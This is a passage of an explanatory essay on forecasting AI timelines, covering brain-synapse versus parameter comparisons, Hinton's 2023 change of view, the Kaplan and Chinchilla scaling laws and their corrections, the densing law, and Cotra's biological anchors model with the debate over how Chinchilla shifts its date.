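| Ability | Share of cortex | Synapses | Network | Parameters | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6% | 1 trillion | PaLM | 540 billion | about 2 |
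| Hearing | 7% | 1.1 trillion | Whisper (transcribes speech) | 1 to 2 billion | several hundred to 1,000 |
| Vision | 30% | 4.8 trillion | Stable Diffusion (makes images) | 0.9 billion | about 5,000 |

If a fixed exchange rate existed, the numbers in the last column would be similar, but they vary by a factor of more than 2,000. Assuming 10,000 synapses per neuron would raise all three numbers tenfold and leave the spread unchanged. Perhaps artificial networks are far more efficient at seeing and hearing, where reusing parameters helps a lot, or perhaps the networks in the table do much easier tasks. The visual cortex interprets a continuous moving scene and helps guide the hands, while Stable Diffusion only produces still pictures. It is also a matter of judgement whether PaLM was as good with language as a person. The table is therefore weak evidence for any particular rate, but fairly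 good evidence against assuming a rate of one to one.

### How much of the brain would a machine need?

The table also suggests that the target of 16 trillion parameters may be too high, because the brain uses many of its synapses for sight, smell, movement and keeping the body alive. If an AI system needed only the equivalent of the language areas, the target would be about 1 trillion parameters, and at one doubling a year, models would reach it four years sooner. But 1 trillion is probably too low, because people also use other parts of the cortex when they reason, plan or picture how objects fit together.

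*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) treats the whole brain as an upper bound because most tasks probably use a small fraction of the brain's capacity, and fairly small networks had already learned to recognise images and play competent Go. It starts from the brain's computation rather than its synapses, and concludes that 2 trillion to 20,000 trillion parameters should be enough to match anything a brain can do in a second. If parameter counts doubled every year, it would take about 13 years to get from the low end of that range to the high end.

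### Does the brain have more synapses than it can use?

A person who read day and night for 80 years at 250 words a minute would cover 10.5 billion words, or about 15 billion tokens. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, 20 times as many, and has several hundred times fewer parameters than a brain has synapses.

Hinton made a similar calculation for vision in his conversation with AIhub. People move their eyes to a new point several times a second, which comes to 5 to 10 billion fixations in a lifetime. If each fixation is a training example and the brain has 100 trillion synapses, it has at least 10,000 synapses per example. Traditional statisticians would regard this ratio as absurd, because a model with so many adjustable numbers could memorise its examples and learn nothing general. Hinton tried the same ratio on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, using a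 network with around half a billion parameters, and it worked. His explanation is that the network stops changing once it stops making errors on the training images, which happens very quickly.

The experiment suggests that a huge surplus of parameters does no harm, but it doesn't show that the surplus is useful. The scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues suggests that it mostly isn't, since extra parameters barely reduce the error when data is the limiting factor. If brains followed that law, a network with far fewer than 100 trillion parameters could match a brain, and the forecast date would be earlier.

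Whether a brain is short of data depends on what counts as an example. The senses deliver roughly 10 million bits a second, which over 80 years comes to about 250 bits for each of 100 trillion synapses, so by this measure data doesn't look scarce. Most of those bits are repetitive, because one moment looks much like the next. But people also choose what to look at and try things out to see what happens, which probably makes their data more informative than random text. A scaling law fitted to language models doesn't show which unit is right for a brain.

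Evolution may also have done some of the learning in advance, but only a limited amount. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* points out that the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, or one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Genes therefore can't specify the strength of each connection, and a much smaller model might perform as well. On the other hand, the same work notes that every extra neuron uses calories and makes the brain heavier and larger, so natural selection should have removed useless synapses.

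This second consideration is a good reason to think that the extra synapses helped our ancestors, but not that a developer would need them. A child has only one lifetime of experience to learn from, and a larger brain may have been the best way for evolution to make use of it. A developer who can supply more data has less need for a large model. On balance, the synapse count looks more like a generous upper estimate of the parameters required than the minimum needed, though this could be wrong if individual neurons are complicated enough.

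### Training compute instead of size

A more radical objection is that neither count matters much by itself, and that training compute predicts capability better. A brain's training compute would be the computation its synapses do per second multiplied by the time it spends learning. A large network trained for a short time could then be as capable as a smaller one trained for much longer. The human brain would be an example of the large network, and a language model would be an example of the smaller one.

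Both kinds of network have spare capacity, which fits this view. Researchers can delete a large share of a trained network's parameters with little loss of performance, and young children have more synapses than adults. In both cases, the learner seems to need more connections while searching for a solution than afterwards. Longer training can make up for a smaller network only up to a point, though, because a network that is too small can't represent the solution however long it trains.

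Leading models became smaller but better after GPT-4, partly because developers trained them on more text. This supports the objection, since an extrapolation to 100 trillion parameters would have missed this progress. Compute doesn't fully explain the progress either, because developers also found better training data and methods. But forecasters who want to use the brain as a target would do better to compare its computation with that of AI models, as biological anchors forecasts do.

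### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton has used the comparison to argue both for and against the view that AI has a long way to go. In 2020 he told MIT Technology Review that GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than the brain (100 trillion synapses divided by 175 billion parameters is nearer 570). He concluded that human-level AI would take a massive increase in scale and several conceptual breakthroughs.

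By 2023 Geoffrey Hinton thought the gap between the number of connections in AI models and in the brain showed how good the machines already were. In CBS News' interview, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), he said the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, against the brain's 100 trillion, yet knew far more than any person. To him this suggested that they had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Fortune (2023) had reported a similar comparison that May, which put the number of connections at 500 billion to a trillion and included the claim that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any single human.

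He had raised this possibility much earlier, in the interview with Robinson, where he said that a brain has a thousand trillion weights but that a trillion might be enough to surpass the brain if the artificial learning rule was better. In 2023 he came to think this was probably true. He told Lazarus of *The Spectator* that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better. *Time* dates the change to February 2023, when he realised that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and was "just not scaled up quite as big".

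He moved his forecasts earlier accordingly. In 2016 he had expected that no one would need to worry about machines taking over for quite a long time. In the CBS News interview he said that AI might well reason better than people in five years, which would be 2028. *Can AGI Think?*, a blog post about his interview with the journalist Steven Levy, reports that he gave a 50% chance that AI will be smarter than us in five to 20 years. MIT Sloan reports that he had come to see AI as a relatively imminent existential threat.

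The logic of this change of mind is reasonable. If a network with a trillion parameters can do what a brain does with 100 trillion synapses, one parameter is equivalent to about 100 synapses, and the target falls from 100 trillion parameters to a trillion, which developers had already reached. But this conclusion depends almost entirely on the judgement that the network is as good as a person, and a forecaster who can judge that directly has little need to count connections.

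Hinton's evidence for that judgement was also one-sided. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus complained that the programme made almost no effort to press Hinton on his facts. An obvious question would have been how much the chatbot had read, since a chatbot that had read far more than a person could in a lifetime could know more even with a worse learning algorithm. Hinton himself gave Lazarus a similar explanation. He said that thousands of copies of a digital system can share what each one learns, like a doctor who has seen 100 million patients. In 2020 he had also said that people are even better than neural networks at learning from a small amount of data. So the networks seem to learn more per connection but less per example than people do, and Hinton's 2023 comparison counted only the connections.

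The comparison also relied on factual knowledge, which in Li's results is tied to model size much more closely than reasoning is. How much a chatbot knew was therefore a poor guide to when it would reason better than people, even if Hinton's date turns out to be right.

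## What a larger model gains when nothing else changes

Comparing models with brains requires knowing how many parameters correspond to a synapse, and nobody has a good estimate. Researchers have directly measured how a language model's error changes with its size, training data and training compute. Their results answer the "all else equal" part of the 2019 question, though the answer depends on which other factors are held fixed.

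They measure a model's error by its loss. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If that probability were always one in seven, the loss would be ln 7, or about 1.95. A model with a loss of 1.95 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens.

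### The 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They also varied the shape of the networks, which hardly affected the loss when the parameter count stayed the same. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 reached a loss within 3% of that of a model with GPT-2's shape, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. This is a good reason to count parameters, since the total captures most of the effect of a transformer's dimensions on its loss.

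With plenty of data and compute, the loss followed a power law:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

A 100-fold increase in N would cut this loss by 30%.

Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget, C, between parameters, N, and training tokens, D. They found that the best N grows as C^0.73, which leaves D to grow as C^0.27. A developer with 100 times more compute should make the model 29 times larger but train it on only 3.5 times as many tokens. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

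Developers mostly followed this advice. They trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on about 300 billion tokens each.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws would eventually break down. They estimated that data should grow roughly as C^0.54, where C is training compute, to keep a model from memorising its training text instead of learning general patterns. Their own recipe increased data with only half that exponent. They expected the laws to fail by about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take an order of magnitude.

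### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
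- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. The loss was high for small models, which had too few parameters, and for large ones, which saw too little text. The best size was in between.
- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the final results.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) used three methods to estimate how the optimal number of parameters grows with training compute. They gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with an estimate of 0.73 in 2020. With an exponent near 0.5, a developer with 100 times more compute should use about ten times as many parameters and ten times as many training tokens. The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

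To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, which has four times as many parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla beat that more than a year early despite being smaller than Gopher, so forecasters who expected progress to come from larger models would have been wrong in this case. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text, so the division of compute between parameters and tokens may not account for the whole gap.

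### Why the two studies disagreed

Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the small steps at the end reduce the loss considerably. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and estimated the results of shorter training from the loss at intermediate points. But a model stopped halfway through a long schedule hasn't been through those small final steps, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose schedule ends at that point.

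This made short runs look worse than they were. The bias favoured small models trained for longer, probably most strongly at small compute budgets, so the best model size seemed to rise faster with compute than it did. Kaplan and colleagues had checked different schedules and found little effect on fully trained models, but they recommended stopping training well before that point.

Hoffmann and colleagues also used larger models, most of them above 500 million parameters, while many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. The relationship between compute and the best model size bends slightly, so a trend fitted to very small models overestimates the best size for large ones. The 2020 study also left out embedding parameters, which matter mainly in small models, and this contributed to the difference in results.

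### The formula and its corrections

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, which remains even if training is perfect. The third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.08 and the data penalty is 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have a loss of 1.85.

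Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants were wrong. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered the results of 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. After leaving out five outliers, they got:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.2849 for data but printed 0.28 in the original paper, and this rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program also stopped too early, because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting error bars were so narrow that they would have needed about 600,000 runs to justify.

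The correction strengthens the main conclusion. The original formula implies that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, which contradicts the other two methods and the way Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with those methods and with Chinchilla's training.

The ratio also holds despite errors in the parameter counts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the published counts differed by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula. They repeated the fit with three sets of counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. When they deliberately distorted the counts, adding random noise or multiplying every count by the same number had little effect on the trend. Adding the same number of parameters to every model had a larger effect, making the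 best ratio drift as compute grew. Leaving out the embeddings causes roughly this kind of error, which helps explain the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues.

These checks all reuse the same training runs, so they can't show that 20 tokens per parameter is right for other text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024), who found that a lower ratio is best for higher-quality data.

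Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla formula also has separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts the same gain from a larger model however little text the model is trained on. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the two interact, as they did in the 2020 laws. In one collection of training runs, the new formula's error when extrapolating to other model sizes was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. Calculations far outside the range of the original runs are therefore rough.

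### A hundredfold increase in size

The table gives the loss the formula predicts for the 100-fold increase in the 2019 question, starting from Chinchilla, using the original and the refitted constants.

| Change | N | D | Training compute | Loss (2022) | Loss (refit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| N up 100×, data fixed | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 100× | 1.87 | 1.91 |
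| N up 100×, compute fixed | 7 trillion | 14 billion | 1× | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| N and D both up 10× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| N and D both up 100× | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000× | 1.75 | 1.85 |

With the data fixed, making the model 100 times larger takes 100 times the compute and reduces the loss by only 0.07. Growing N and D together would give the same loss with much less compute. According to the original formula, both would need to be 2.8 times larger, which takes 8 times the compute. The refit raises these estimates to 4.5 times larger and 20 times the compute.

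With compute fixed, the larger model is much worse because it can train on only 14 billion tokens, or one for every 500 parameters. Its true loss would probably be even higher than the formula predicts. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues left out had the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, and the formula fitted them badly. Some losses in that group were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute.

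Increasing both the parameter count and the training data by 100 times works well but takes 10,000 times the compute. It also takes 140 trillion training tokens, over nine times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

Taken literally, the 2019 poster's condition of equal compute and equal available data means that a developer could train a dense model 100 times larger only by ignoring 99% of the data, and the model would be worse. Readers who thought such growth would bring transformative AI closer must have been assuming extra compute, perhaps without realizing it. Because size and data are linked, the Chinchilla result also matters for forecasts like biological anchors, which start from an assumed model size.

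### Getting the same ability from fewer parameters

A sensible developer would make a model smaller than even the Chinchilla ratio suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. The ratio does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

According to the refit, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters, or 35 billion, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take 30% more compute, but running it would take half as much per token. The savings would offset the extra training compute once the model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users, which a popular model could easily exceed.

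Making up for fewer parameters with more data quickly becomes inefficient. To match Chinchilla's loss, a model with 17.5 billion parameters would need 29 trillion tokens and over five times Chinchilla's training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of data would be enough. So a model still needs a minimum size to reach a given loss, at least if training methods don't improve, but that minimum can be several times smaller than the size the 20-token rule recommends.

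Distillation is another way to get a capable small model. However, *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared several small models, made by distillation or by cutting parts out of a larger model, with their parents, and only Gemma-2-9B had more ability per parameter than its parent. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the others had too little training. This comparison doesn't show that distillation fails, because a developer who wants a small model would otherwise have to train one of the same size from scratch. Distillation also means that the largest model a developer publishes may be distilled from a larger one, so published sizes may understate what developers have built.

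The 2019 poster excluded mixtures of experts, the one kind of model whose total parameters could grow 100-fold with compute and data fixed, because a developer can add experts without using more of them for each token. The Chinchilla formula can't be used to estimate the benefit, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to dense models. They cite Clark and colleagues (2022), who found that extra experts help less as models get larger. But they add that this study used a fixed number of training tokens and may have underestimated the gains.

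Reasoning at run time can change a model's ability after training, when N and D are fixed. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so a model with a tenth of the parameters can generate ten times as many tokens of reasoning for the same compute. On a hard mathematics problem, that may well be a better use of the compute than a larger model. Training loss doesn't capture any gain from this reasoning, since it measures only how well the model predicts the next token of existing text.

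### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how quickly the model size needed for a given ability is falling. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. If a 4-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

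To estimate a model's effective size, the researchers first trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a formula for their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score. They used the curve to convert a model's score into an equivalent loss, and the formula to find the size of a reference model that would reach that loss when trained on a trillion tokens. That size is the model's effective size.

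Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By the autumn of 2024, the best small models had reached about 3. The highest density on record doubled about every 3.3 months. Four months after Mistral-7B came out, a model with about a third as many parameters (2.4 billion) matched its performance.

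According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time for density at 3.5 months. At that rate, less than two years of progress in density matches a 100-fold increase in size. Taken at face value, the law implies that a model's release date matters much more than its parameter count.

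One reason not to take the density trend at face value is that training on more data raises a model's measured density. Xiao and colleagues compare every model with a reference model trained on a trillion tokens, however much text the model itself used. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 8 billion parameters would have a density of about 1.2 if trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and 2.9 if trained on 15 trillion, with no change in method. Llama's developers made almost exactly this change in data between the first and third versions, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better data. The trend is real progress for someone who wants to run a model cheaply, but part of it comes from spending more on training.

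Benchmark scores may also be inflated. Xiao and colleagues admit that some developers train on material resembling the test questions, and that their analysis couldn't correct for this. A paper on *soft contamination* argues that growing training sets contain more and more text that prepares models for the tests, so recent gains reflect both real improvement and practice. But *The Contamination Paradox* cites evidence that leaked test questions make little difference to models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Many of the densest models are trained this way, so contamination may explain less of the trend than it first seems.

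Prices are a partial check. Xiao and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, a better model, cost $0.075 in August 2024, about 267 times less. But better software, cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices, and the claim that Gemini 1.5 Flash is better depends on benchmarks.

The law also can't continue for long. Over six years, a doubling every 3.5 months multiplies density by 1.6 million, so GPT-3's ability would fit into about 110,000 parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, that network could store only 55 kilobytes of facts. Li found that factual recall at a given size has hardly improved, and explains that newer models make better use of the parameters that hold language and procedures but can't store more facts. The densing law is therefore best read as describing a few years of rapid progress on certain benchmarks,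 and the 3.5-month doubling time shouldn't be used as a constant in timeline forecasts.

### From loss to abilities

Forecasting AI timelines requires estimating what a model can do, and the loss formula doesn't give that. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide sudden changes in ability. They compared it to economic growth, which looks smooth in total but doesn't show which inventions produced it.

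Loss is only loosely connected to test scores, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. The original formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94, a difference of less than 0.06, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Its score was higher in conceptual physics (67% against 49%) but lower in college mathematics (32% against 37%). Making a model 100 times larger without changing its training data would reduce the loss by slightly more than the difference between these two models. Although increasing size alone is an inefficient way to improve a model, it might therefore still raise test scores noticeably.

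Researchers can fit a curve, usually S-shaped as in Xiao and colleagues' method, that relates loss or compute to the score on a particular benchmark. The score stays near chance while the loss is high, rises steeply over a fairly narrow range as the loss falls, and then flattens near the maximum. The same fall in loss can therefore raise a score a lot or leave it almost unchanged, depending on where the model starts on the curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a similar curve from training compute to the best scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. A more flexible curve gave much the same result for closed models whose compute is known.

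The steep part is hard to find in advance. *Road of Large Language Model*, a review of the field, describes abilities that are absent in small models and appear in larger ones past a threshold that is hard to predict. Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem when most of their small reference models did no better than guessing. They had to add larger, well-trained models from their own MiniCPM series before they could fit the curve.

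Nobody can tell how low a model's loss must be for an ability that no model has yet shown. A forecaster who knew that a model with 7 trillion parameters would have a loss of 1.87 would still have to guess whether that was low enough for the model to run a research programme unaided.

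## Biological anchors, a forecast with parameter count as an input

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates when a developer will be able to afford to train a single transformative model. It starts from the human brain, which avoids having to guess how low the model's loss must be. Cotra estimated how many operations a second a brain performs, worked out how many parameters a network running at about that rate would have, and derived from that number how much data its training would take. She multiplied the computation by the data to get the training compute, then estimated when somebody would pay for it.

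### From a brain to a parameter count

Cotra's central estimate is that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as many, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, because the network designs of 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain's. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to read three or four words, so a model that reads 1,000 times faster than a person doesn't count as 1,000 times larger.

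Cotra derives the parameter count from this rate. Typical networks do between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run. To work at a human pace, a model would have to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, a range Cotra bases on how often synapses fire, how fast people read and speak, and human reaction times. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ operations per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settles on about 30 operations per parameter per second, slightly above the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, because developers have a reason to keep parameter counts down. This gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ (300 trillion) parameters.

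Choosing the ratio takes some judgement. A dense language model does about two operations per parameter for each token, and a person reads about five tokens a second. At that reading speed, the model would do 10 operations per parameter per second. Using this ratio would make the model three times larger, at 10¹⁵ parameters.

### The formula

Cotra then calculates training compute as:

Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

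- F is the number of operations the model does per subjective second (10¹⁶).
- P is its number of parameters (3 × 10¹⁴).
- K and α are constants that turn a parameter count into the number of data points needed for training. A worked example in the report uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that make up one data point.

With these values, K × P^α is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter. Because α is below 1, a model with ten times as many parameters needs only 6.3 times as many data points.

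The horizon is the input Cotra was least sure about. It is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. When the task is predicting the next word, the effect is clear almost at once, so the horizon is about a second. If the task is to run a research project, it might take a year to know whether the change helped.

Cotra argued for a long horizon mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The usual training procedure is far less efficient. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players practise for a few years. A developer might therefore have to train the model to learn efficiently, with each data point being an attempt to master a new skill over weeks or months. Evolution seems to have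 selected for this ability over whole generations, which also suggests a horizon of months or years.

The horizon could turn out shorter for several reasons. People can reward a model for steps that look promising without waiting for the result, or break a long task into short ones. Short-term skills may also make up for weak long-term ones. OpenAI's Dota system played well with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game takes about 20, because its fast tactics compensated for mediocre strategy. Cotra also tried a simple model in which some fraction of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills ten times longer, and so on up to about 32 years. A fraction of 80% gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, and a fraction of 20% gives 4.4 years. Nobody knew which was closer to the truth, so she split the possibilities into short, medium and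 long variants.

### The anchors and their weights

The three variants use the same brain-based model size and differ only in the horizon. Cotra calls them neural network anchors and adds three other anchors.

The genome anchor keeps F at 10¹⁶ but sets P to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might do something similar. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a network, since each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training needs a long horizon.

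She also had some evidence against it. She estimated that training a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and 3 billion parameters. (The report gives the parameter count in this calculation as 10¹¹, but its total is correct only with 3 billion.) At her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, training would cost $200 million, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. If the genome set the number of parameters, training would cost only about $2 million, and somebody probably would have done it.

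The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use a parameter count. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does in its first 32 years, about 10²⁴ operations, multiplied by 1,000 because artificial systems learn less efficiently and lack the knowledge babies are born with. Cotra then adjusts this estimate upwards, since companies could already afford the lowest amounts of compute in its range and hadn't produced transformative AI with them. The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a small worm.

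| Anchor | Middle value of horizon | Parameters | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | not used | not used | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 5 years | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 9 hours | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1 year | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | not used | not used | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

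The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The weights come from Cotra's report. A 2022 Epoch AI summary swaps two of them, giving 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one.

Anchors that use parameter count as an input therefore carry 75% of the total weight. For the medium horizon, the central values imply 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points of nine hours each, or about 650 billion years of experience, and 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. The median in the table is about seven times lower, presumably because Cotra combined whole probability distributions rather than single values.

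Epoch AI later criticised the model in *Direct approach* for its many free variables and broad range of possible requirements. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude. But Cotra had little basis for a narrower range, and the weights at least show readers where her uncertainty lies.

### When somebody can pay

At 2020 prices, the medium-horizon median would cost about $300,000 trillion. According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

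- Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and level off after falling a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

After 2025, these rates together multiply the effective compute a developer can afford by about 2.5 a year. The forecast gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

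Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary, suggests reading the curve roughly as the probability that transformative AI exists by each date, even though being able to afford a training run isn't the same as having carried it out. A developer might need years to assemble the data and chips, but somebody might also build transformative AI sooner by a method other than training one enormous model.

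### What a tenfold change in size does to the date

In the neural network anchors, F and P are proportional because Cotra derives one from the other. If a transformative model needs ten times as many parameters, it also does ten times as many operations per subjective second. At α = 0.8, it needs 6.3 times as many data points, so training takes about 63 times as much compute. At α = 1, training takes 100 times as much.

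The resulting delay in years is the logarithm of the factor by which required compute rises, divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor. If affordable training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold larger model arrives 2.6 years later at α = 0.8 and 2.9 years later at α = 1. At 2.5-fold growth, the delays are 4.5 and 5 years.

Raising P tenfold without changing F has a smaller effect. It multiplies the compute by 6.3, which adds just over a year at fivefold annual growth. Even moving across Cotra's full range of parameter counts, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, would add only 4.6 years, while moving the horizon from 32 seconds to a year adds 8.6. Disagreement about the parameter count therefore affects this forecast less than disagreement about how long a model must wait for feedback.

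P is also the size a transformative model would need, not the size of the largest published model, so raising P moves the date later. The 2019 question was about growth in published models, which is not an input to the formula. News of 10,000-fold growth would change Cotra's forecast only indirectly, for example by showing that developers were spending more than she had assumed. Someone who responded to that news by raising P would get a later date, when the news should probably make it earlier.

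### Chinchilla moves the date both ways

The Chinchilla study appeared in March 2022, and readers soon disagreed about how it affected the forecast. Jacob Hilton started the argument in a comment on nostalgebraist's post *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The study had found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which means α = 1 instead of Cotra's 0.8. If a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones, it would then need 100,000 times as much data instead of 10,000 times, and so ten times the compute her report assumed. Hilton thought this would move the forecast a few years later, to the extent that a forecaster relied on the neural network anchors.

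His figure of 100,000 was only an illustration. Cotra's model has 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, and over that gap the change in exponent multiplies the compute by 4.4. But Chinchilla's ratio is also higher to begin with. Counting each token as one data point, its 20 tokens per parameter is about nine times what Cotra's constants give at 300 trillion parameters. A tenfold increase in compute is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it delays the forecast by only 1.4 years at fivefold annual growth, or 2.5 years at the slower rate.

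Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the result should shorten timelines overall because developers had just learned that they could reach a given level of performance with less compute than they had thought. In Cotra's model, he said, this meant lowering the estimate of how many parameters a transformative system needs.

nostalgebraist agreed that timelines ought to get shorter, unless data became hard to find, but explained why Cotra's model moves the other way. Its parameter count is fixed by the brain's computation, so it is always waiting for a "sufficiently expensive model". If researchers find a way to make small models better, the model ignores the improvement and goes on waiting for a network of the original size. If they find that a network of that size should train on more data, the date moves later.

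So the forecast should move later if model size is held fixed, but earlier if performance is. When α is 1, compute grows with the square of P, so cutting the required size by a factor of 3.2 would cancel Hilton's tenfold increase. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. If the same ratio applied to a transformative model, Kokotajlo's effect would outweigh Hilton's. But that is a big assumption, since a comparison of two language models doesn't show how either compares with a brain.

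Hilton replied to Kokotajlo that better methods should shorten a forecast only if they go beyond what the forecaster already expected. He didn't think Chinchilla amounted to several extra years of progress, so he expected a much smaller effect. This is a fair point about Cotra's model, which already assumes that algorithms improve every year, so adding all of Chinchilla's gain would count some of it twice. nostalgebraist also noted that the new exponent was less surprising than it looked, because Cotra's distribution had given substantial weight to α = 1 or higher.

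Cotra agreed with Hilton in 2022 and listed the need for more data as a reason for somewhat longer timelines. Some readers objected that finding a better way to train models was no reason to expect transformative AI later, since developers could still use the old method. The update is correct within Cotra's forecasting model, which holds the size of the AI model fixed. The objection is a strong argument against holding the size fixed, because developers responded to Chinchilla by building smaller and better models.

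### More routes from Chinchilla to a date

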